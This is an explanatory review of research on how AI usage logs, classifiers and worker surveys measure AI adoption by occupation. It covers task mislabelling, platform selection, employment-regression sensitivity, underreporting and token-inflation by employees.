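AI companies check their classifiers by testing whether a label fits the text of a conversation. A label that fits can still match the conversation to the wrong occupation, because the text rarely shows the user's job. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from comparing the companies' logs with a survey in which people first report their jobs.

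### A survey that starts with the occupation

Bick and colleagues survey about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 online in each wave. In four waves, from August 2025 to May 2026, they asked about individual work activities. Respondents typed in their job title, chose a matching occupation, and ticked which of its ten main activities they do, 4.7 on average. AI users then ticked those that AI helps with.

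Reading documents to gather technical information had the highest adoption rate of any activity, at 61.3% of the workers who do it. Several activities had a rate of zero, including driving trucks and preparing treatment areas for patients. Rates for whole occupations ranged from 5.3% of animal caretakers to 87.3% of computer and information research scientists, and more than four-fifths of occupations had rates above 20%. An occupation can have a higher rate than any of its activities because a worker who uses AI for just one part of the job counts as a user.

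Theoretical exposure only partly predicts these differences. Of the scores that Bick and colleagues tested, a 2021 score that compares the abilities each job needs with what AI can do explains 53% of the variation in adoption between occupations. The strictest version of the 2023 rubric, which gives no credit to tasks that need extra software, explains about 5%, and a score from 2018, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, explains less than 1%. The scores are much less informative about individual workers, since a worker's exact occupation explains less than 18% of the variation in whether workers use AI, and the exposure scores explain about half of that.

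Some of the mismatches are large. The rubric's most generous version predicts that 54% of receptionists would use AI, but only 7.6% said they used it. For construction equipment operators, it predicts 19.5%, but 60.7% said they used AI. The 60.7% figure is hard to believe. The survey reports results for occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and chance alone can produce a standard error of up to 11 percentage points in a sample that small. An online panel may also attract the equipment operators who are most comfortable with computers.

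### What a task's share of chats measures

Chat logs can't show an adoption rate, because they leave out everyone who doesn't use AI. Bick and colleagues set out what a task's share of the log contains instead:

share of chats = (share of all work × adoption rate × chats per use) ÷ all chats.

"All chats" here is the product in brackets added up over every task. An invented economy shows how the three factors mix:

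| Task | Share of work | Adoption rate | Chats per use | Product | Share of chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | 10% | 30% | 10 | 0.30 | 62.5% |
| Translating documents | 10% | 30% | 1 | 0.03 | 6.25% |
| Answering customers | 40% | 30% | 1 | 0.12 | 25% |
| Checking contracts | 5% | 60% | 1 | 0.03 | 6.25% |
| Everything else | 35% | 0% | – | 0 | 0% |

Suppose fixing software and translating documents make up equal shares of work and have the same AI adoption rate. If each software fix takes ten chats and each translation takes one, fixing software looks ten times as common in the log. Suppose checking a contract also takes one chat, and its adoption rate is twice that of translation. If there is half as much of it to do, it has the same share of chats as translation.

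The number of chats per use probably matters most for ChatGPT, because OpenAI counts messages while the other two companies count whole conversations. Differences in each task's share of work affect all three logs.

Chat shares can still help estimate productivity. If every task needs the same number of chats per use, the economy's gain is the share of work that AI assists, multiplied by the average gain across chats. If AI assists 20% of work and the average gain is 30%, productivity rises by 6%. But the 20% must come from another source, such as a survey, because the chat shares would be the same if AI assisted only 2% of work.

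### How far the records disagree

Bick and colleagues calculated each activity's share of all the AI-assisted activities that workers ticked in the survey. They then measured the correlation between these shares and the shares in logs from ChatGPT, Claude and the free version of Copilot. A correlation of 1 would mean that two records have the same pattern, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

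| Records compared | 332 activities | 332 activities, order only | 37 broader activities | 9 broadest activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

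All six correlations in the first column are below 0.4, so by that measure one company's log looks like a poor guide to AI use in general. The second column compares only the order of the activities, and the three logs are fairly similar in which activities are common and which are rare. They differ mainly in how much use the most common activities get. A single activity accounts for half of the total squared difference between the survey and ChatGPT, and ten activities account for 87%.

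These are the top activities in each record, as percentages of AI use:

| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers whose occupation lists it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 0.1 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Designing software and computer systems | 2.0 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| Gathering information | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 23.2 | 6.6 |
| Directing an organization's operations | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 43.0 |

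Using broader categories reduces some of the disagreement. If one classifier puts a request under gathering information and another puts it under obtaining information about products, a single category for getting information removes the difference. Such differences seem to explain much of the disagreement between the ChatGPT and Claude data, whose correlation rises from 0.38 to 0.94 with broader categories (though nine data points can't measure a correlation precisely). The survey's correlation with each of them also rises, but stays below 0.6. Copilot's log remains an outlier at every level.

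Copilot data suggest that results depend on the product as well as the classifier. The free Copilot data come from 2024. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied almost the same classification method to 105,000 conversations from February 2026 with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into Microsoft's office software. Writing and editing made up more than 20% of what those users were trying to do, a very different result from the one for free Copilot, though the users and dates also differed.

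The Claude figures have a further weakness because Anthropic publishes shares for O*NET tasks, which Bick and colleagues had to convert into shares for the 332 activities. When a task was linked to several activities, they split its share equally, which can't be right in every case. They also used Anthropic's data from March 2025. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations in its chat app, slightly more than before. Those tasks are narrower than the 332 activities, so the 24% doesn't conflict with the 46% that Bick and colleagues found for Claude's top ten activities.

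### Why classifiers choose generic tasks

O*NET's tasks usually combine an activity with its purpose. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks a chatbot for help analyzing data. O*NET lists "Research topics in area of expertise" as one of the professor's main activities, and the analysis is part of that research. But a classifier that sees only the conversation may choose "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns", which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

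Editing is the clearest case. Lawyers edit contracts and scientists edit papers, but O*NET treats this as part of preparing legal documents or doing research. It lists editing as a separate activity only for occupations that together employ 2.4% of workers. Counts and colleagues offer the same explanation for why editing is far more common in Microsoft 365 Copilot than in the official descriptions of work in banking, consulting and manufacturing. When they grouped users by job title, the share of prompts for refining existing content ranged from 17% among software and IT staff to 38% among people in real estate.

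Classifiers sometimes choose generic labels because researchers tell them to. For *Working with AI*, Microsoft's researchers used a prompt with the example of a user who wants a research paper spellchecked, and labeled the goal "Edit written materials or documents". *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matches public chatbot conversations to O*NET tasks using a classifier instructed to keep a task if the core skill overlaps, even when the subject differs, and to reject only tasks with no conceivable connection. Labels this broad are useful for studying which skills people use AI for, but they are poor evidence of whose jobs it affects.

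The labels become misleading when an analyst uses them to assign chats to occupations. If all workers asked for editing equally often, only 24 of every 1,000 editing chats would come from people in occupations that list editing, yet the analyst would attribute all 1,000 to those occupations. People in those occupations presumably ask more often than other workers, but even if they asked ten times as often, they would account for only 197 of the 1,000. In that case, editing chats assigned to the wrong occupations would alone make up about 12% of ChatGPT use.

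Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation figures built from chat labels are probably inaccurate, and they name Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure as one of the measures that rely on them. The effect on observed exposure may be smaller than these numbers suggest, because a task needs 100 observations to score above zero, and additional observations don't raise its score. Editing requests from people who aren't editors can help an editor's task reach that minimum, but can't raise its score further. Misclassification is a greater risk for tasks that lose conversations. If a classifier labels lawyers' requests as editing, the task of preparing legal documents could fall below 100 observations and score zero.

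When conversations are matched to the wrong task, it can also look as if people aren't yet using AI for the right one. A banker who asks Copilot to improve a letter about contract terms is already using AI to negotiate, even if the log records only editing. Counts and colleagues found that activities making up an estimated 36.6% of work in banking, including negotiating contracts, didn't appear in their Copilot data. They suggest that such gaps show where AI use could grow. That may be true of some gaps, but others may come from mismatched conversations. Across the activities that did appear, how often users sought help with an activity had a correlation of −0.01 with the amount of that activity in the labor market.

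### Is the survey any better?

The survey also has gaps, some of which exaggerate the disagreement. Its 0.1% figure for editing certainly understates how much editing people do with AI, because most workers never saw editing among their ten activities. A sales manager who uses ChatGPT only to polish emails has to decide which of the listed activities those emails belong to, and might tick one, several or none.

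The survey also counts each ticked activity once, whether the person uses AI for it every hour or twice a month, so use appears more evenly spread across activities than in message logs. The ten most common activities account for 22% of AI use in the survey and between 46% and 61% in the logs, and part of that gap must come from the difference in counting.

Limiting the list to ten activities seems a smaller problem. Bick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the mix of activities that respondents saw and the mix in O*NET's full lists, weighted by employment. Adoption rates for activities were also fairly stable from wave to wave, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.76. These rates could still be inaccurate, since office workers also gave consistent answers about their computer use and most of those answers were wrong.

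Earlier waves of the same survey, which covered basic activities instead of O*NET's tasks, give the strongest sign that both kinds of record are partly right. Writing was the most common use of AI in those waves, as it was in ChatGPT's log. So survey answers and logs can match when the categories describe what the AI does, and much of the later disagreement probably comes from how O*NET describes jobs.

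Bick and colleagues therefore suggest sorting chats with a list of basic activities. Companies already do this alongside O*NET. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), OpenAI also sorted its data into its own 24 categories. Counts and colleagues used a separate list of what users want, and found that almost a quarter of prompts were requests to edit text. Such lists make the labels more accurate, but analysts can't use them to calculate an exposure score for lawyers or nurses unless they also know who sent the messages.

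### Managers and management tasks

Anthropic found a similar mismatch among its own users. Its survey, which began in April 2026, linked about 9,700 people's answers to samples of their Claude sessions. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions. People in computer and mathematical jobs showed no such gap, making up roughly 30% of respondents and a comparable share of use.

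Anthropic thinks managers use Claude for things other than management. It notes that many respondents, especially experienced ones, named judgment and management as abilities AI lacks. Its explanation is plausible, since managers also write code, plan trips and fill in spreadsheets. If managers had as many sessions each as other users, at least four-fifths of their sessions went to tasks from other occupations.

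But some of those sessions were probably management work. A manager who asks Claude to soften a performance review is managing somebody, though the text alone suggests editing. The survey by Bick and colleagues supports this interpretation. Its most common AI-assisted activity was directing an organization's operations, and 33.5% of the people who did this said they used AI for it. The same activity made up 0.2% of Claude use and almost none of ChatGPT use.

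Neither survey can show how much of the gap comes from misfiling. Anthropic's respondents aren't representative of all its users, and managers may have been more willing to answer. Managers may also use Claude less often than programmers, which would lower their share of sessions even if every label were correct.

### Setting generic work aside

*Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's July 2026 study, covered more than 800,000 work-related messages. OpenAI knew the users' occupations because they had stated their role when signing up for ChatGPT Business. A classifier matched each message to a detailed work activity, and OpenAI compared that activity with the activities O*NET lists for the user's occupation.

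Before making the comparison, it set aside activities that resemble the work of most of the occupation groups. The researchers also moved some activities into this "generic" category by hand, including editing written materials. The results were:

| Category | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Generic | 61.5% |
| Within the user's occupation | 21.8% |
| Associated with another occupation | 16.8% |

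This prevents the worst error, crediting everyone's editing to editors. It also shows that well over half of the messages could have come from almost any office, so their content can't identify the sender's occupation. But a lawyer's contract edits and a marketer's advertising edits both end up in the generic category, so tasks such as preparing legal documents still look less AI-assisted than they are. In an appendix, OpenAI instead counts generic messages toward the user's own occupation, which it can do only because it knows who sent them.

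The study's main finding is that, among messages that weren't generic, 43.5% concerned work associated with another occupation. OpenAI suggests that AI may be helping people take on tasks they would once have passed to a colleague. That surely explains some of these messages, but a classifier that misses the purpose of a request would produce the same pattern. For example, calculating financial data was one of the three most common finance tasks among users in every group outside finance. That could include a salesperson working out a discount, which was an ordinary part of selling long before chatbots.

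OpenAI acknowledges that it can't tell how the same people would have divided their work without AI. The study also took users' roles from their business accounts but their messages from their individual accounts. If people do their main job in the business account and use the individual account for everything else, the study will overstate how often they use AI for tasks outside their occupation. Customer experience staff had the highest share of non-generic messages outside their occupation, at 77%.

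## Whose work is missing from AI usage records?

An AI company's usage records leave out everyone who has never used its product, even if the company matches every conversation to the right task. This matters because the missing workers differ from the users. Programmers, for example, use chatbots far more than cooks do, so even a very large set of records can describe an unusual part of the workforce. The difference between one product's users and the whole workforce is called platform selection.

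### Who is absent

People who don't use AI at work are the largest group missing from AI usage records. They make up more than half of US workers in the survey by Bick and colleagues, and their share varies by occupation. In results from the survey's 2024 waves, reproduced by Yin and Ogut, 47% of managers but 8% of food preparation workers had used AI at work in the previous week.

Each company's record also omits people who use its rivals' products. In the same 2024 data, 73% of people who used AI at work used ChatGPT, 46% used Gemini and 12% used Claude (respondents could name several). These shares have probably changed since then.

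Some records leave out employers' accounts. Anthropic's API data omit firms' use of Claude through another company's service. Google's study included only the free tier of its API. According to Empirical Economics of AI, an online collection of research summaries, Anthropic's chat sample excludes Team and Enterprise accounts. If that is right, the sample lacks many of the people whose employers pay for Claude, and they may be among the heaviest users of Claude at work.

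AI built into other software is harder to trace. In 2024, 40% of people who used AI at work used it this way. When a recruiter clicks a button to summarize a résumé, the request may reach an AI company through the recruitment software's account, without any record of who clicked.

Workers whom AI has already replaced are the hardest to find in usage records. If a company replaces its support staff with a chatbot, the former staff no longer have work conversations to record. If the chatbot runs on Claude, Anthropic's API record will contain customer service tasks but no customer service workers. If it runs on a rival's model, Anthropic's record will contain neither. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage records are better at capturing AI that helps workers than AI that replaces them. This seems right for chat logs, but less so for API records.

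### Comparing conversations with jobs

Yin and Ogut measure platform selection with a ratio:

representation = occupation's share of conversations ÷ occupation's share of employment.

A ratio of 1 means that an occupation is as common in the record as in the workforce. These are the results for some broad groups in Anthropic's February 2026 data, with ratios calculated from the published shares:

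| Occupation group | Share of US jobs | Share of consumer conversations | Ratio | Share of enterprise records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 9.5 | 51.7% | 15.2 |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 7.4 | 5.2% | 3.7 |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 3.1% | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 17.6% | 1.5 |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.6 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
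| Food preparation | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

("Consumer" here means the Claude app, and "enterprise" means Anthropic's API.)

The ratio describes the tasks in the record, which can differ from the users' own occupations. By this measure, managers are underrepresented in the Claude app, but in the mid-2026 survey by Anthropic (2026), they were about three times as common as in the US workforce. For education, the ratio overstates the number of educators. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that conversations in this category were mostly help with coursework and developing teaching materials, so many of the apparent teachers must be students.

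The excess of computing work is surely real, though. People with computing jobs were even more overrepresented than managers among the survey's respondents. Anthropic also found that US states with more computing workers use Claude more per person, and that this accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use between states.

A high ratio is less clearly an error. Yin and Ogut treat it as a distortion to remove, but two other sources treat it as a finding. The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* makes a similar adjustment for workforce size to find out which occupations use AI disproportionately. Anthropic does the same for countries, and reads Denmark's ratio of 2.1 as a sign that Danes use Claude about twice as much as expected for a population of their size.

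Which view is right depends on the question. Removing the difference makes sense for estimating what AI could do in each job, since programmers should not score higher just because they like Claude, but it would discard real information about where AI is changing work now. Yin and Ogut found a correlation of between 0.25 and 0.39 between the ratio and the share of workers in each occupation who report using AI at work, so part of what they call selection is adoption.

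### Drift between releases

Anthropic released five sets of occupation data covering December 2024 to February 2026. Yin and Ogut sorted occupations into exposure quartiles by their share of conversations. Between the first and fifth releases, 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quartile, and 4.4% moved by two or more. The overall ranking changed much less, with a correlation of 0.85. But many studies compare the most exposed quartile with the rest, so an occupation that moves into or out of that quartile can affect their results.

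Yin and Ogut attribute the drift mainly to changes in who uses Claude. They point out that 37% of occupations changed quartile between the second and third releases, when Claude Code launched, compared with 14.5% between the fourth and fifth.

There are other causes, however. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations in the Claude app since November, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Programming also moved from the app to the API. A programmer who switched from the app to Claude Code would lower computing's share of the app records and raise its share of the API records, even while doing the same job.

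The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the drift. Computing's share of consumer conversations in the first release is 28% in the text but 37% in an appendix table. The share was 32% in the fifth release, which is a rise from the text's figure but a fall from the table's. A fall is more likely, because Anthropic's own figures show a decline from 40% in March 2025 to 34% in November.

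### Changing only the platform

To see whether the choice of record affects research on jobs, Yin and Ogut used 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey, a US government survey, for 2015 to 2024. They asked whether employment fell more after 2022 among people in more exposed occupations. In simplified form, their model is:

chance of being employed = occupation effect + state effect + year effect + personal characteristics + β × (exposure score × after 2022).

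(This β is unrelated to the 2023 rubric's score of the same name.) The occupation effect removes permanent differences between jobs, and the year effect removes changes that affect everyone. A negative β means that employment fell more, or rose less, in exposed occupations. Yin and Ogut ran the same model with ten different exposure scores. They put all the scores on a common scale, so each β below is the change in employment, in percentage points, for an increase of one standard deviation in exposure:

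| Exposure score | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of consumer Claude conversations, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| The same, August 2025 | −0.163 | −0.072 |
| The same, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| Share of Claude API records, August 2025 | −0.144 | −0.062 |
| The same, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
| Microsoft Copilot score | −0.191 | −0.161 |
| Microsoft Copilot score, reweighted | −0.110 | −0.036 |
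| Observed exposure | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Observed exposure with February 2026 data | −0.155 | −0.001 |

Yin and Ogut correctly call these ten estimates uniformly negative. The eight that they didn't reweight run from 0.116 to 0.222, a factor of 1.9. They give that factor for all ten, but with the two reweighted scores included, the largest estimate is 22 times the smallest.

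The paper's other main claim, that the consumer and enterprise channels disagree in sign, comes from a separate set of six estimates. For these, Yin and Ogut rebuilt observed exposure using data from one channel at a time:

| Data used to rebuild observed exposure | Consumer, all years | API, all years | Consumer, without 2020 and 2021 | API, without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | −0.087 | +0.015 | +0.006 | −0.042 |
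| November 2025 | −0.098 | +0.041 | +0.048 | −0.047 |
| February 2026 | −0.076 | +0.055 | +0.069 | +0.025 |

The two statements are therefore compatible, but the sign reversal is weak evidence. None of the API estimates differs significantly from zero at the 5% level, and only one of the consumer estimates does. Leaving out the two pandemic years swaps the signs in the first two rows and makes both estimates positive in the third.

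Yin and Ogut argue that the reversal must come from different users, because both channels use the same models, classifier and rubric. But people also use the channels differently, since programs send the requests to Anthropic's API. Claude Code splits programming work into many small API calls, which Anthropic labels as distinct tasks. One programmer could therefore produce far more API records than conversations for the same work. The label "enterprise" is also imprecise, since Anthropic (2026) says only that the API mostly captures use by businesses.

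A more direct objection comes from the first table, where the estimate from August 2025 API data is −0.144 if the score is an occupation's share of records, but +0.015 if it is the rebuilt version of observed exposure. The API users are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the change of sign. Part of the change may come from the survey sample, which varies because each score covers different occupations. The regressions in the first table use between 8.6 million and 12.3 million people's records, while those in the second use between 4.5 million and 5.8 million.

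None of the estimates should be read as AI's effect on employment. The method assumes that exposed and unexposed occupations would otherwise have followed the same trend. According to the paper's main text, seven scores pass a test of this assumption, but according to its appendix, six of seven fail. The estimate for observed exposure also shrinks almost to zero when the pandemic years are excluded.

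Yin and Ogut rightly reply that they don't need parallel trends to show that the choice of record matters. The estimate based on consumer Claude conversations nearly doubles between the first and fifth releases, and the gap is even larger without the pandemic years. The evidence that the estimate is unstable is much stronger than the evidence for the explanation.

Later data don't always give larger estimates. When Yin and Ogut rebuilt observed exposure with each successive release, the estimated fall in employment shrank from 0.113 to 0.083 percentage points. Moving from the oldest data to the newest could therefore make the estimated effect grow or shrink, depending on how the score uses the conversations.

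### What reweighting does

Yin and Ogut propose a correction that divides each occupation's exposure score by its representation ratio. Suppose one occupation scores 0.4 and has four times its fair share of conversations, while another scores 0.1 and has a quarter of its fair share. Reweighting changes the first score to 0.1 and the second to 0.4, which reverses their ranking.

Reweighting shrinks the employment estimate for observed exposure by 93%, from 0.139 to 0.010, and the estimate for Copilot by 42%. Yin and Ogut expected the Copilot estimate to shrink less, because Copilot's pattern of use is closer to the makeup of the workforce. But two scores are weak evidence for a general rule, and the result depends on including the pandemic years. Without those years, reweighting shrinks the Copilot estimate by 78% and increases the estimate for observed exposure.

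The correction also changes which jobs look most exposed. Statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries are near the top before reweighting, while customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers lead afterward. Statistical assistants fall 340 places, customer service representatives rise 145 and office clerks rise 132. But these figures come from a chart that compares a ranking by share of Claude conversations with a ranking by reweighted observed exposure, so some of the movement comes from switching measures. Customer service representatives were already second in Anthropic's published ranking.

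More fundamentally, the correction wrongly assumes that an occupation's observed exposure rises in proportion to its conversations. Once a task has passed the reporting threshold, extra conversations don't raise the score. If programmers doubled their use of Claude without changing the kind of use, their observed exposure would stay about the same, but their representation ratio would nearly double, so reweighting would cut their score by almost half.

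Reweighting also can't correct for workers who are missing from the records. Cooks and dishwashers have an observed exposure of zero, which stays zero when divided by any ratio. Occupations gain from reweighting if they have some recorded use and many workers, which is why cashiers and office clerks gain so much.

If a score is just an occupation's share of conversations, the corrected score contains no information about AI use. Dividing the share of conversations by the representation ratio leaves the occupation's share of employment, as Yin and Ogut acknowledge. This affects their example of an imaginary $10 billion retraining fund. Dividing the fund by share of Claude conversations would give well-paid, highly educated occupations $3.87 billion more than dividing it by share of employment. But dividing it by employment would give the largest occupations the most money even if AI could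 do none of their work. The example shows how much the mix of occupations in Claude's records differs from the workforce, but not who needs retraining.

### The assumption behind the bounds

Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range, and don't claim that reweighting gives the true answer. For observed exposure, the range is a fall in employment of between 0.01 and 0.14 percentage points. They do the same for Anthropic's comparison with the government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.70 percentage points lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in observed exposure, or 0.38 points lower after reweighting. On this basis, 45% of the published relationship comes from platform selection.

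The true value must lie within the range only if the selection of occupations into the record and the selection of tasks within those occupations bias the estimate in the same direction. Early adopters might bring Claude the tasks where AI helps most, which would overrepresent both occupations with a lot of AI-friendly work and the AI-friendly tasks within them. Yin and Ogut find this plausible but say that current data can't confirm it. Confirming it would require a survey of how a representative group of workers spend their time, using the same task categories as the AI records.

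Programmers are heavily overrepresented in the Claude app, but much of their coding has moved to the API. The app could therefore contain too many programmers and too little of their most exposed work. These two kinds of selection would pull in opposite directions, so the true value could lie outside the range. The range also leaves out sampling error, and each end of the projections range has a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points.

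Other sources give results well outside that range. When Yin and Ogut compared different AI measures with employment projections, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with projected growth 1.50 percentage points lower for Copilot and 1.74 points higher for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure deserves little weight because the published data give only one value for each of five broad occupational groups.

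The survey by Bick and colleagues is a better check because it includes non-users and people who use any AI product. Occupations where more workers said they used AI at work had higher projected growth, by 1.67 percentage points per standard deviation. So the estimate from a source without platform selection has the opposite sign from both ends of the range. Missing users can't fully explain this, because adoption and observed exposure measure different things, and they still would if a chat log covered every worker.

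## Do people hide or inflate their use of AI?

Surveys reach workers that AI usage records miss, but they depend on honest answers. People have reasons to deny using AI, such as a ban at work or a fear of looking lazy, and some now have reasons to exaggerate. Employers' targets for AI use can distort the usage records too, because staff may use AI just to meet a target.

### Asking students about their friends

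Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI, but the students put the figure for their peers at about 90%. When a separate group was shown the two figures and asked why they differed, they mainly said that students don't want to admit using AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas concludes that the true figure is much closer to 90%.

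The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. The second group could only guess at other people's motives. Students may also overestimate how much their friends use AI, because a classmate with ChatGPT open is easier to notice than one without it. The researchers had no record of actual use, so they couldn't test either explanation.

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment instead of asking about friends. Half the respondents see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, the sensitive statement is true of about 30% of people. Among Vietnamese undergraduates, the estimated rate of cheating with AI was almost three times as high with this method as with direct questions.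 But cheating is more shameful than most AI use at work, and *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review, warns that such methods can confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

### Answers checked against logs

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) offers a better test. It reports a randomised trial in which researchers allowed some students to use AI for a learning task and provided a ChatGPT account. Permission raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points in the account logs and by 60.9 points in the students' answers. Students particularly underreported drafting and editing, the uses closest to having AI do the work. But they had permission, so they had less to hide than someone breaking a rule.

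These results imply very different corrections to survey figures. In May 2026, 45% of US workers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their job. If workers underreport as much as the students in the trial did, the true figure is about 49%. If they underreport as much as the gap between students' reports of their own use and their peers' use suggests, it is about 68%. The trial is stronger evidence because it recorded what people did, but both studies were of students, so neither shows how workers answer.

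People may also misreport because they don't know their own habits. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, focusing on personal questions. The participants underestimated how often they asked AI to make judgments and decisions for them, and often expressed surprise at an analysis of their own prompts.

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that students' stated uses of AI at a liberal arts college broadly matched published logs from Claude and ChatGPT. But those logs came from other people, and the comparison covered only the mix of uses, which would have looked the same if students had understated every use by a third.

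People can also say they used AI when they didn't. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 38.8% of participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk said they had used AI to fill in the survey, compared with none of those recruited through Prolific. The researchers suspect that some of the Mechanical Turk participants chose answers at random.

### Hiding AI use at work

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people, in which 61% said they had avoided revealing when they used AI and 44% said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies. Respondents admitted this to researchers, so people who hide their AI use from a manager don't necessarily hide it in surveys. Concealment is probably a bigger problem for surveys of firms, in which one person answers for everyone. It could partly explain why US firms report low adoption while individuals report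 much higher use.

Workers choose whom to tell about their AI use. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes people who hide it from managers but discuss it openly with peers, and consultants who don't tell fixed-price clients how much time it saves. If a consultant uses AI to finish a five-day job in three days but logs five, the timesheet won't show the two days saved.

Others don't mention AI. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, 39% disclosed AI use only if a client asked, and 7% wouldn't disclose it at all. Bans can also lead people to hide their use. Some of the blind and low-vision software professionals in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) used AI secretly at companies that prohibited it. If they used personal accounts, the AI provider would have a record of this work but the employer wouldn't.

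Another motive is fear of being judged, which knowledge workers describe in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026). Experiments suggest the fear has some basis. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants punished people for using a language model, even though the task was only counting emojis.

But stigma can also reduce AI use itself. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who had reason to worry about how they would look followed AI advice less often and gave fewer correct answers. A low survey figure from a workplace that disapproves of AI could therefore be accurate.

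Some people underreport their AI use without realizing it. A recruiter, for example, may not know that the software that ranks job applications uses AI. Promising anonymity might encourage someone to admit to secret use, but it wouldn't help this recruiter answer correctly.

### Targets and leaderboards

Where employers encourage AI, workers may instead overstate their use, as Imas expects. Most of the documented cases, however, involve real use with little purpose. Employers often measure AI use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so workers can raise their figures by giving AI more to process.

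Amazon is the best-documented case. It wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and tracked token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. In May 2026, the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reported that employees were automating non-essential tasks to show managers that they used AI more. Amazon dropped one leaderboard, Kirorank, that month.

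A Microsoft engineer gave The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* a first-hand account of asking AI questions that the documentation already answered and having it prototype features the engineer didn't intend to build. The engineer did this to avoid looking like a low user rather than to top a leaderboard. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use, though a competition alone doesn't show that the use was wasteful.

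There is good evidence that some staff at Amazon and Microsoft wasted tokens, but these reports don't establish what share of use was wasted. Rising bills have since weakened the incentive to inflate use. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use by June.

*Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an October memo in which Amazon calls token counts "deeply flawed" as a measure of productivity but still maintains that its measures of AI use "correlate well with the outputs that matter". Amazon advises managers to check whether the output of their heaviest AI users has risen to match their use.

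Pointless use has a limited effect on observed exposure, because the measure doesn't count tokens. The task in the earlier example, with 600 work conversations and 400 API records, scores 0.85. If a firm's staff add 400 pointless API requests, the automated share rises from 70% to 79% and the score rises to 0.89. The effect would be larger for a rare task, since pointless requests could bring it above the 100-observation minimum and raise its score from zero to more than 0.5.

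### What workers think AI can do in their jobs

In April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, now and in 12 months. Users chose from five bands ranging from "almost none" to "nearly all". Anthropic compared the answers of about 9,700 respondents with up to 20 randomly chosen Claude sessions per person from mid-May to early June. It excluded people with fewer than five sessions.

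Workers in occupations with higher observed exposure tended to say that AI could do more of their work, but their estimates were systematically higher than their occupation's observed exposure. Anthropic gives two reasons for the gap that don't involve exaggeration: few workers do every task in their occupation, and its survey mostly reached people who use AI more.

An example shows how these reasons work together. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks that take equal time and AI can do four of them, so its exposure is 40%. One worker does five of the tasks, including all four that AI can do, and correctly reports that AI can do 80% of those five. Another does the other five, none of which AI can do, and correctly reports 0%. If only the first worker uses Claude, a survey of Claude users will give an exposure of 80% rather than 40%.

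The two measures also differ in what they cover and when. Workers judged what any AI could do in spring 2026, while observed exposure depends on Claude use up to November 2025 and on the 2023 ratings.

Anthropic converted each answer to the midpoint of its band, which also adds to the gap. If the lowest band runs from 0 to 20%, a worker who thinks AI can do nothing in their job counts as 10%, so workers in an occupation with zero observed exposure will always appear to report more exposure than was observed.

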